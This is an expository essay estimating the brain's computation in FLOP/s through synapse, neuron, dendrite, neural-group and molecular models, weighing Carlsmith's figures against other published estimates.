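The simplest model counts one FLOP for each synaptic event, because a program can reproduce a spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage by adding the synaptic weight to a running total. The program doesn't need to multiply the weight by the input, because the input is always one (a spike) or zero (no spike).

Artificial networks use two FLOP per connection, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to add the result. But the input corresponds more closely to a firing rate than to a single spike. If a neuron signals the value five by firing five times, an artificial network can pass on the same value with two FLOP. That is 0.4 FLOP per spike, so one FLOP per synaptic event isn't a strict minimum.

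Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, arrived at a much higher figure in 2010. He argued that the synapse's effect over time is an essential part of its computation. The channels that a neurotransmitter opens don't all open and shut at once, so the current through them rises and fades over roughly 20 milliseconds. This matters because a neuron may fire if two inputs overlap and stay quiet if the first has faded before the second arrives. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this time course, at least one for the weight and at least ten for learning, or about 50 in total. With 2.4e14 synapses and five spikes per second, that gives

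2.4e14 × 5 × 50 = 6e16 FLOP/s

which he considered a lower bound. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same 50 FLOP give 1.2e15 to 1.2e16. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for complications that nobody has identified yet. It does not come from a model that needs 100.

In simple cases, a program can handle the time course with less computation. If every input to a neuron fades by 5% per millisecond, for example, the program can keep one total for the whole neuron, reduce it by 5% each millisecond, and add each new input when it arrives. The result is the same as following every input separately, and each event still requires only one addition. If the inputs also take time to rise, a second running total is enough. This shortcut stops working when synapses on the same neuron have many different time courses, or when one input alters the effect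 of its neighbours, as can happen in dendrites. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that modellers could summarise the time course easily or leave it out.

Synapses are also partly random, since a spike often releases no neurotransmitter. The probability of release at a single site ranges from below 10% to above 90%. A model can imitate this by drawing a random number from a fairly simple distribution, which Paul Christiano expected to take little compute. Most network models leave the randomness out entirely. The brain can make a synapse reliable by giving it many release sites, which suggests that some of the unreliability saves resources. However, the computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that it is an open question whether the brain controls release in more complicated ways. If it does, drawing random numbers wouldn't be enough to imitate it.

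The precision of a synapse affects how many bits each FLOP must handle. Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli cite experiments in which synapses seemed to have as few as two strengths, or one bit, although they also cite evidence for finer gradations. The neuron's voltage, to which the program adds these weights, may need 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

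Low precision makes each operation easier for a computer to perform but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Comparing a synaptic estimate with a computer's speed at 32 or 64 bits therefore makes the brain look harder to match than it is. Robert Freitas made the opposite error in 1996. He estimated that the brain handles 1e14 one-bit signals per second, divided by 64 because supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, and concluded that the brain was equivalent to about one teraflop, or 1e12 FLOP/s. This assumes that a computer can replace 64 separate synaptic events with one 64-bit operation, and there is no general way to do that.

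### The cost of learning

The estimate so far has treated the weights as fixed, but brains learn by changing them. An estimate for everything the brain can do has to include learning new tasks. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so the best available guide is the amount of computation required by learning methods that people have proposed or used.

In Hebbian rules, neuroscience's classic proposal for how synapses change, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and sometimes on a third signal, such as a reward. The simplest version multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the receiving neuron's activity and by a learning rate, then adds the result to the synapse's weight. That takes three FLOP, and more elaborate versions take four or five.

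Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial networks. After each try, the computer works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This takes a second, backward pass through the network, which requires about as much computation as the first, so learning roughly doubles the total. Three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates in this range, although researchers have argued for years about whether real neurons could do anything like gradient descent.

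A simple synaptic weight that changes easily learns quickly but soon loses old information, while one that resists change learns slowly. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse with several internal variables that change at different speeds and influence one another, so that it can learn quickly and still retain old information. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues later put synapses of this kind, with 30 extra variables each, into artificial learning systems and found that the systems forgot less of what they had learned earlier. Such a synapse might take 30 times as much compute as a simple one if compute grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the programs took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Carlsmith uses a very uncertain range of 2 to 30 times the compute of a simple synapse.

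Taking 1e14 synaptic events per second, one FLOP for each event without learning, and one Hebbian update per event, the totals are:

| Way of learning | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 1e14 |
| Gradient descent | 2e14 |
| Hebbian rule | 4e14 to 6e14 |
| Benna–Fusi synapse | 2e14 to 3e15 |

Even the most compute-intensive of these adds less than two orders of magnitude, but some methods would add far more. Second-order methods, for example, also track how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another, and a complete table of such pairs for 1e14 synapses would have 1e28 entries. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain does this.

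Slow changes to synapses probably take very little computation to simulate. Over two weeks in adult mice, 3 to 5% of the small spines that hold many synapses disappear and a similar number grow. If the human brain replaced 5% of its 1e14 synapses in that time, it would build about four million new ones per second. A simulation could use a million FLOP for each and need less than half of 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But slow changes may depend on conditions that vary quickly. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired a few milliseconds before the other, and a model would have to track that timing.

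Carlsmith estimates that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, possibly less than 1, and calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic estimate. Forecasters who want only the compute needed to run a trained AI system may be able to leave out much of the compute for learning, because many such systems never change their weights after training. They would still need to include synaptic changes that last for seconds or less, because these may help people hold things in mind during a task.

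### Charging for events or for time-steps

All of these estimates contain a choice that makes more difference than any of the models of learning in the table. They charge for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation can also update every synapse at every time-step, whether or not anything has reached it. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the calculation is

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s

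The lowest result now equals the highest one from counting events. The increase is large because a synapse that receives 1 spike per second is idle for 999 of every 1,000 steps, and one that receives 0.1 is idle for 9,999 of every 10,000. Using steps of a tenth of a millisecond would multiply the result by another ten, and so would using ten FLOP for each update.

In a 2009 simulation, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM updated each neuron at every time-step but each synapse only when a spike reached it. Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates multiply by time-steps throughout, which is partly why their figures are so much higher than those in this section.

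Whether counting events is legitimate depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the synapse doesn't change, or changes predictably, the program can skip that time and calculate the new state when it is needed. For example, when a quantity fades at a constant percentage rate, its value after 340 milliseconds takes one short calculation instead of 340 small ones. Time-steps become necessary when the synapse keeps responding to something unpredictable, such as the changing voltage of the dendrite or chemicals from nearby cells, and those responses affect what the brain does later. Carlsmith assumes that such responses usually don't matter enough to require time-steps. He says that this assumption "is doing a lot of work", and some of the experts he consulted treat time-steps as the default.

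AI chips are fastest when they multiply large blocks of numbers together, and they usually do the multiplication even if most of the numbers are zero. A program that processes only the active synapses avoids that waste, but it has to fetch weights from scattered places in memory, which these chips do slowly. If counting only synaptic events gives 1e15 FLOP/s for a brain, running the same computation may therefore require a machine with a much higher rating. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, which is reasonable when estimating how much arithmetic the task requires. A forecaster who wants to know which chips a developer would have to buy has more reason to account for it.

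### Whether synapses are the right thing to count

One reason to count synaptic events is that neurons affect one another mainly through synapses. A model of the brain can ignore any process inside a cell that never changes the signals the cell sends. Most neuroscientists think synapses also store much of what the brain has learned, and there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron.

Artificial networks provide an argument that Merkle and Mead didn't have. The units in these networks do little more than add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total, yet the networks can write software and prove theorems. Weighted connections are therefore enough to build very capable systems. This makes it plausible that brains also get most of their ability from connections, and that the other things synapses do are less important or serve to keep the cell working. No model that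 includes more of the biology has had comparable practical success.

The analogy between synapses and weights supports counting connections better than any particular number of FLOP per connection. Artificial networks can use the same weight many times in one run. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and performs about 1e10 FLOP per image, which is more than 150 FLOP per parameter, because it applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. The brain has no obvious way to do this, since each synapse connects two particular cells. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could therefore need far more or far less compute than the brain, depending on its design.

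The compute estimate also depends on how often the network runs. The model in Cotra's forecast has 3e14 parameters and performs 1e16 FLOP/s. At two FLOP per parameter, that is about 17 runs per second. An artificial network that ran once per millisecond, as many brain simulations do, would need about 60 times as many FLOP/s. No fact about synapses makes 17 the right number. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which makes a rate of roughly this size seem sensible for some tasks, but signals pass through many neurons in succession during that time.

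A critic can object that synaptic events are too coarse or too fine a unit. They would be too coarse if the molecules in a synapse do something more complex than change a weight, or if dendrites combine inputs in ways that addition can't reproduce. Kurzweil allowed for such dendrites in 2005 by counting 1,000 calculations per event, which raised his estimate to 1e19.

Synaptic events would be too fine a unit if the brain uses many synapses to do the work of one. Single neurons are noisy, so a group that carries the same signal is more reliable than any of its members. A digital computer doesn't need the extra copies. Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar wrote in 2017 that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. A network of 5,000 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses receiving one spike per second each, would have 25 million synaptic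 events per second. A model that updated ten variables every millisecond, each from a weighted sum of all ten, would use about 200,000 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth as much. This estimate may be too low, because the animals in these experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and their neural activity might vary in more ways during harder ones. Carlsmith did not pursue the idea, but he put it at the top of his list for further investigation.

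He also gave rough probabilities for the compute needed by a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the role it has in the brain. He put 60% on 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, 15% on less and 25% on more. Such a model can't merge neurons into groups, so the 15% doesn't include the savings that Wärnberg and Kumar's result might make possible.

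## Counting neuron firing and the processing inside neurons

The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, so one might expect the neurons themselves to add almost nothing to an estimate of its compute. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought that the cost of firing decisions would be lost in the noise next to the cost of synapses. But the synaptic estimates charge only for arriving spikes, of which there are 1e13 to 1e15 per second across the brain. A simulation can instead update every neuron every millisecond, whether or not it fires:

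1e11 neurons × 1,000 time-steps per second = 1e14 updates per second

This falls in the middle of the range for synaptic events, and updating a neuron can take much more computation than adding one synaptic weight.

A simple program has to update so often because a neuron could fire at any moment, but a cleverer program might not need to. Paul Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over many time-steps and then computing all its spikes for that period at once. Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate assigns 1,200 FLOP to each spike and none to the time between spikes, which at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second comes to only 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The larger figures below assume an update at every time-step, and they would fall if either shortcut works.

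### Neuron models from a threshold to a whole cell

Neuroscientists have built neuron models at many levels of detail. The table shows how much computation five of them require. Most of the figures come from Carlsmith, who took those for the second and third models from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per update | Time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
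|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3e4 | 1e15 |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2e6 | 1e17 |
| Deep network fitted to a cortical cell | 2e7 | 1 ms | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| Detailed biophysical model | perhaps 1e10 | 1 ms | perhaps 1e13 | perhaps 1e24 |

The threshold unit, the most familiar unit from artificial networks, outputs zero if its total input is below zero and otherwise outputs the total. Its output depends only on its current input.

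Izhikevich's model uses one equation for the neuron's voltage and another for a slower variable that makes the neuron more or less ready to fire. This lets the model fire more slowly as an input continues, or delay a spike when the input is weak, as real neurons do. The older integrate-and-fire model, in which inputs add to a leaking voltage that resets after each spike, takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond and can't do either. Izhikevich thought modellers should avoid it for that reason.

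The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, calculates the currents that produce a spike by describing how channels in the neuron's membrane open and close and how ions flow through them. It takes about 100 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. Izhikevich argued that the extra computation adds very little, because a change of variables turns a class of Hodgkin–Huxley-type models into his own. Carlsmith also thinks that modeling every neuron this way would be more than the brain's tasks require. His range for firing decisions runs from 1e13 FLOP/s, based on the threshold unit, to 1e17, based on Hodgkin–Huxley, and he uses Izhikevich's 1e15 as a reasonable default.

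The length of the time-step matters as much as the equations. David Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with extremely short steps. Carlsmith mentions 0.001 milliseconds as an example, which would require 1,000 times as much computation as one-millisecond steps. But Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps for networks that recognise digits and continue sequences of them, so very short steps may be needed to reproduce a network's exact rhythm but not to perform its tasks.

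### A deep network that imitates one cell

The first three models treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real dendrites are long and branching, and different branches can have different voltages at the same time. Some branches also produce their own spikes. The last two rows of the table include this processing, and the size of their values is based mainly on one study.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020 preprint, published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an artificial network has to be to predict what a cortical neuron will do. They simulated a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex in detail, with 12 types of channel in each segment of its dendrites. They placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every segment, for a total of 1,278 inputs, and stimulated them with random spikes. Then they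 trained networks to predict from these inputs, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

As a check, the researchers first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the cortical cell, they tried fully connected networks of many sizes, but none worked. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each moment in time, fit well with seven layers of 128 units. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911.

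The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher spike score to a random millisecond that contains a spike than to a random millisecond that doesn't. Random scoring gives 0.5. At 0.9911, about nine of every 1,000 silent milliseconds still score higher, on average, than a millisecond with a spike. The fit is good but not perfect, because silent milliseconds vastly outnumber those with spikes, and even a small share of them is a large number.

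Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, a neurotransmitter receptor. The current through it depends on the local voltage as well as on the neurotransmitter, so one synapse's effect depends on the activity of nearby synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets inputs interact even when they arrive at different times. When the team removed the NMDA conductances from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. Modelling a single branch with nine NMDA synapses took only four hidden units, so the complexity seems to come from many such branches acting together.

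Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 different ways, and each of the other six combines the 128 outputs of the layer before it, again over 35 milliseconds:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps

other layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-and-add steps

That is roughly 10 million steps per millisecond. At two FLOP per step, the total is 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells, which is two million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire brain.

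More than half of these FLOP have little to do with the cell's complexity. Every millisecond, the first layer again multiplies all the inputs from the last 35 milliseconds by their weights, although most of those inputs are zeros. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units would still need the same 5.7 million steps if it used the same time window. Removing the NMDA receptors therefore greatly reduces the number of layers but might not halve the FLOP, so the FLOP count is a poor measure of how much the dendrites compute.

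Multiplying by 1e11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, though this matters less. The cerebellum has many granule cells with few synapses, but leaving out half of the neurons to allow for them would only lower the total to about 1e21.

The figure of 1e24 for the detailed simulation is much less reliable. Beniaguev and colleagues had reported in 2019 that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation, so Carlsmith multiplied the network's FLOP/s by roughly 1,000. But running time depends on the hardware and software as well as on the number of operations. Counting the simulation's parts gives a much lower number. It has about 640 dendritic segments, and if each needed as many operations as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the cell would need 8e8 FLOP/s. Multiplying by ten to allow for the extra channels gives 8e9 per cell, or about 1e21 for the brain. This count omits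 the operations that link the segments and any need for shorter time-steps, but those would have to multiply the total by 1,000 to reach 1e24.

### Smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one, and they released their data so that others could try. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) presented a smaller model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. It has a few "memory units", values that each fade at their own rate. Every millisecond, a small network uses the new inputs and the old memory values to update the memory. In one version, the model first adds up the inputs that lie close together on a dendrite.

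| Model fitted to the simulated cell | Adjustable parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, without branches | 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose network with memory | 266,000 | at least 0.991 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The smallest successful model uses each parameter about once per millisecond. At two FLOP per use, it needs about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e18 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells. This is roughly 2,000 times less than the seven-layer network needs for the same quality of fit, and only about ten times more than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Most of the computation that dendrites appeared to require was therefore due to the particular network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate them.

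But the results do not support the simplest neuron models. The integrate-and-fire model's score means that it ranks about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds above an average spike, ten times as many as the larger models do. The memory model also fitted much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that lets inputs interact. The branched version works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours. The team points out that the necessary model size also depends on what counts as a good enough fit. Nobody knows how good a fit the brain's tasks require.

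Earlier studies with looser standards used even simpler models. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's responses with a two-layer network and 82% with a single layer. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues found in 2018 that one nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree was enough to predict another cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy.

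The evidence above comes from rodent cells or models of them, and human cells may do more. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues 2026) is a set of networks released with a paper that found human cortical neurons to be functionally more complex than rat ones. The team trained a fixed three-layer network to imitate each of 24 simulated cells, 12 human and 12 rat. A cell's complexity score is higher when the network imitates it less accurately, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. An AUC of 0.99 gives a score of 0.5, and an AUC of 0.9 gives a score of 1. The score measures how poorly this network fits a cell, not how large a network would be needed to fit it well, so a score of 1 does not mean that a cell needs twice the compute of one that scores 0.5.

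Anatomy gives a better idea of the correction. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 average 11.6 millimetres in total length, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describes simulations in which about 25 NMDA-driven spikes could occur independently in a human cell's dendrites, compared with 14 in a rat's. If compute is proportional to either dendritic length or the number of independent spikes, the correction is about a factor of two.

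### What the cell contributes

Predicting every spike a neuron fires may take far more compute than performing the neuron's function. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. It leaves open how much of this potential the brain uses.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network by trying to teach it a task suited to such a network, such as reading handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single biological neuron could do this. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports a version of the test on a simulated rat layer 5 cell. The researchers used a deep network that imitates the cell to work out how each synapse's strength and position should change. After this training,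 the simulated cell classified natural images and sounds much better than an integrate-and-fire neuron could. It also learned to tell whether a string of ten bits contains an odd number of ones, a task called 10-bit parity.

This is good evidence that dendrites can do more than add up inputs, but not that they do the equivalent of 2e10 FLOP/s. An artificial network can solve 10-bit parity with ten threshold units and an output unit, which have about 110 connections between them and need a few hundred FLOP per answer. The result also relied on a training method that a living cell has no known way to use. Bicknell and Häusser (2021) wrote that nobody knew whether neurons can learn to exploit their dendrites, and proposed a learning rule that might let them.

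In 2017, Jason Moore and colleagues found that rats' dendrites spiked five times as often as the cell body during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded voltages along the dendrites of mice in a virtual environment. When the experimenters moved the rewards, the dendrites kept information about the old locations. When they changed the whole environment, the outer dendrites responded to the new locations before the cell body did. This looks like separate processing in the dendrites, but the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau warned that some of the effect could come from the surrounding network of densely connected cells.

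In a few small circuits, scientists know what the cells are for, and simple models describe them well. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley models can reproduce these rhythms, and very different cell and synapse settings produce nearly the same rhythms, so an exact copy of each cell is unnecessary. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, cautions that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between rhythms. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal dodge approaching objects appears to use its elaborate dendrites to take logarithms, add and multiply, which a computer can do directly. However, scientists may understand these circuits because they are simple.

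In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from memory-unit neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters between having more neurons and making each one more complex. The best networks were between these two extremes, and the same was true when the number of FLOP was fixed instead. In a test of predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the best layer had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and with four times as many parameters it had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The earlier study had found that imitating the cortical cell takes 10 to 20 memory units. Neurons of about this complexity may therefore be an efficient way to build a brain, although networks of about a thousand neurons on two tasks can't establish that. If they are, a model that used only simple units would need more of them to perform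 as well, and an estimate that ignores the inside of the neuron would be somewhat too low.

### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, offered a general reason to think that dendrites can't add much computation. Many forms of dendritic processing add up some of a neuron's inputs and then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the branches form a tree, each input joins the total through only one branch, so there can't be more of these functions than inputs.

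Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, charging one FLOP for an addition and ten for a nonlinear function. Without dendrites:

1,000 additions + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

With ten dendritic branches that each process 100 inputs:

10 × (100 + 10) in the branches + 10 additions at the cell body + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Dendritic branches raise the FLOP count by only 11%. Each branch adds 11 FLOP, so even in the extreme case of one branch per input, they would add 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times the original count. The argument would fail if every branch received every input, as units do in a fully connected network, but that can't happen in a tree. The argument also assumes that each nonlinear function takes few FLOP. Spikes that travel from the cell body back into the dendrites complicate it. Several of Carlsmith's experts found the argument plausible, but Shaul Druckmann did not.

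It has a more serious problem when combined with the synaptic estimates in the previous section. The calculation charges for all 1,000 inputs at once, as if every synapse did something at every time-step. If each input receives one spike per second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average. With one-millisecond steps, and with every branch updated at every step, the costs are:

| Dendritic branches | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
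|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1e15 |
| 10 | 1 + 100 + 10 + 10 = 121 | 1e16 |
| 100 | 1 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,111 | 1e17 |
| 1,000 | 1 + 10,000 + 1,000 + 10 = 11,011 | 1e18 |

Ten branches now multiply the compute by eleven instead of raising it by 11%, and 1,000 branches multiply it by 1,000. The tree still limits the number of branches, but this no longer keeps the compute low, because the synaptic compute it used to be compared with is now almost zero.

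The argument would work again if a program could update a branch only when a spike reaches it. Each spike would then require one addition and one nonlinear function in its branch and the same at the cell body, a total of 22 FLOP regardless of the number of branches. Whether this is possible depends on what a dendrite does between inputs. An NMDA current that lasts for tens of milliseconds would not prevent it if the current fades predictably, but a branch that can produce a spike some time after its last input would need more frequent updates.

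### Spike timing and spike rate

How often to update a neuron also depends on which features of its spikes affect other neurons. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the exact times of spikes matter, or only the number of spikes over some period.

The exact timing of spikes matters in some places, such as in barn owls, which use very precisely timed spikes to work out where a sound is coming from. Other evidence favours firing rates. Devices that let paralysed people control machines with brain signals work by counting spikes in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. Many neurons also respond to the same stimulus with different spikes each time, which would be a poor way to send a message that depends on timing. Romain Brette replied in 2015 that this variation may not be random, since the neuron itself may have changed between trials.

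A simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman supports a different argument for rates. They changed a single spike among millions, and within half a second the entire network was firing in a different pattern. Random events in cells shift spikes all the time, yet people go on thinking. So if the brain is similarly sensitive, thinking that takes longer than half a second can't depend on the exact pattern of spikes across a large network. Timing could still matter briefly and locally, as it does in the owl. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

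The time resolution a neuron model needs could change the estimate a great deal. If each update takes ten FLOP, updating 1e11 neurons every tenth of a millisecond would take 1e16 FLOP/s, while updating them every 100 milliseconds would take 1e13 FLOP/s. The resolution also affects how to interpret the studies of the layer 5 cell, because both teams trained their models to predict spikes to the nearest millisecond. A model that only had to predict firing rates might be much smaller.

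When experimenters inject the same fluctuating current into a pyramidal cell several times, some spikes recur and others don't. A 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner found that simplified models could predict 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes. This is a good result for simple models, but the experimenters injected the current into the cell body, so they didn't test how well the models capture processing in the dendrites.

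### Groups of neurons as the unit

A neuron that fires once per second will usually produce no spikes in a tenth of a second, which is about how long a person takes to recognise an image. No other cell could read its firing rate in that time. A thousand neurons carrying the same signal would together produce about 100 spikes in that time, enough for a fairly accurate reading. So if the brain uses firing rates for fast tasks, it probably uses groups of neurons to carry each one, and a computer would then need less than one update per neuron to do the same work.

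Wärnberg and Kumar's work suggests that ten variables can describe a group of 5,000 neurons. If so, simulating the group would take about 2e5 FLOP/s, compared with 6.5e7 for Izhikevich's model of the same neurons. The brain has enough neurons for 20 million such groups, so the total would be 4e12 FLOP/s, less than half the figure for the model that needs the least computation in the table of neuron models.

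That total leaves out the connections between groups, which could take much more computation than the groups themselves. If each group received input from 1,000 others, and each of its ten variables depended on all ten variables in each of those, the group would need 100,000 multiplications and additions per millisecond. The whole brain would then need 4e15 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than before and higher than the estimate for Izhikevich's model without synapses. The reduction in computation from modeling groups therefore depends on how much information they need to exchange, which Wärnberg and Kumar's ten variables don't determine. Sandberg and Bostrom's list likewise has an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of 1e8 groups, which allows each group 1e7 FLOP/s.

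Ten variables may also be enough to describe what a group does during one task but not what it could learn to do. The 5,000 neurons have some 25 million synapses, and training on a new task could make their activity vary in ways that the old ten variables can't express. A model made of groups could then perform a skill the brain already has but not learn a new one, so the small amount of computation it needs would be enough to run a trained system but not to match everything a brain can do.

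## Counting molecular processes and signals beyond the synapse

Some authors count the molecules inside cells, a finer unit than synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and get totals of 1e21 operations per second or more. A few of these totals are claims about how much the brain computes. The largest are only estimates of the compute needed to simulate the brain, as one might estimate the compute needed to simulate a hurricane.

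### Proteins and microtubules

Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argued that models of the mind are wrong to ignore chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and many of them act as switches that other proteins turn on and off. Thagard, a philosopher, compared Kurzweil's estimate of 2e16 calculations per second with what we would get if every protein in the brain counted as a processor. His printed figures are:

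a billion proteins × 100 billion neurons = 1e17 processors

1e17 processors × 1 million = 1e23 calculations per second

The first line is a mistake. A billion times 100 billion is 1e20, so his assumptions give 1e26. Carlsmith lists the estimate as 1e21, which matches neither figure.

The calculation has worse problems than its arithmetic. The million is a guess at how many neurons one hormone-releasing neuron can influence, and Thagard admits that he doesn't know how to estimate this. He then applies it to every protein, including those unrelated to hormones. The calculation also lacks a rate. Multiplying processors by connections gives a number of connections, which equals calculations per second only if each connection does one calculation per second. Thagard's more cautious claim, that the brain has more computing elements than neurons, may well be right, but it doesn't provide a number.

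Microtubules are protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape and move material. In 2006, the physicist Jack Tuszynski treated their building blocks as switches. Carlsmith reports the resulting estimate as 1e21 FLOP/s, while Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, report it as 1e28. The higher figure fits the assumptions Sandberg and Bostrom report, about 1e19 bytes of switch states that can change every billionth of a second.

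If 1e28 were right, each neuron would perform about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom object that a large brain would then seem unnecessary, especially since neurons use so much energy. Other cells contain microtubules too, so counting the same way would give a huge amount of computation for the liver. The 1e28 figure is also more than a million times the number of bits the brain's energy supply could erase in a second.

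The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff make the more radical proposal that microtubules hold quantum superpositions (combinations of several states at once) and that consciousness depends on these superpositions. If each of the brain's roughly 1e16 microtubules stored one quantum bit and they all worked together, no ordinary computer could simulate them, and an estimate in FLOP/s would be useless.

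Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would break down within 1e-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. Supporters of the quantum theory reply that cells may have some way to protect them. In 2024, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The quantum theory predicts an effect like this, but so does any theory in which microtubules affect how neurons work, and the experiment didn't measure quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom think a working copy of a brain is very unlikely to need quantum computation.

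### What a molecular simulation would require

Carlsmith reports two figures from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who has led large brain simulation projects. A 2012 article gave his estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 video, he put a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules at about 4e29 FLOP/s. The figures differ because they are for different simulations.

Sandberg and Bostrom get such large numbers by multiplying the number of things to track by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of time-steps per second.

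| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | FLOP per update | Time-steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrical state of cell segments | 1e15 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Metabolome: concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
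| Proteome: the same with proteins added | 1e19 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The row for spiking neurons should come to 1e19, an inconsistency Carlsmith also noticed. The figures are rough, and the 1,000 FLOP per update stays the same from the electrical level down to single molecules.

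The first and last rows differ by 28 orders of magnitude. The number of items accounts for 12 of these, the FLOP per update for 3, and the time-steps for 13. So the biggest reason for the 1e43 figure is that molecules move extremely fast.

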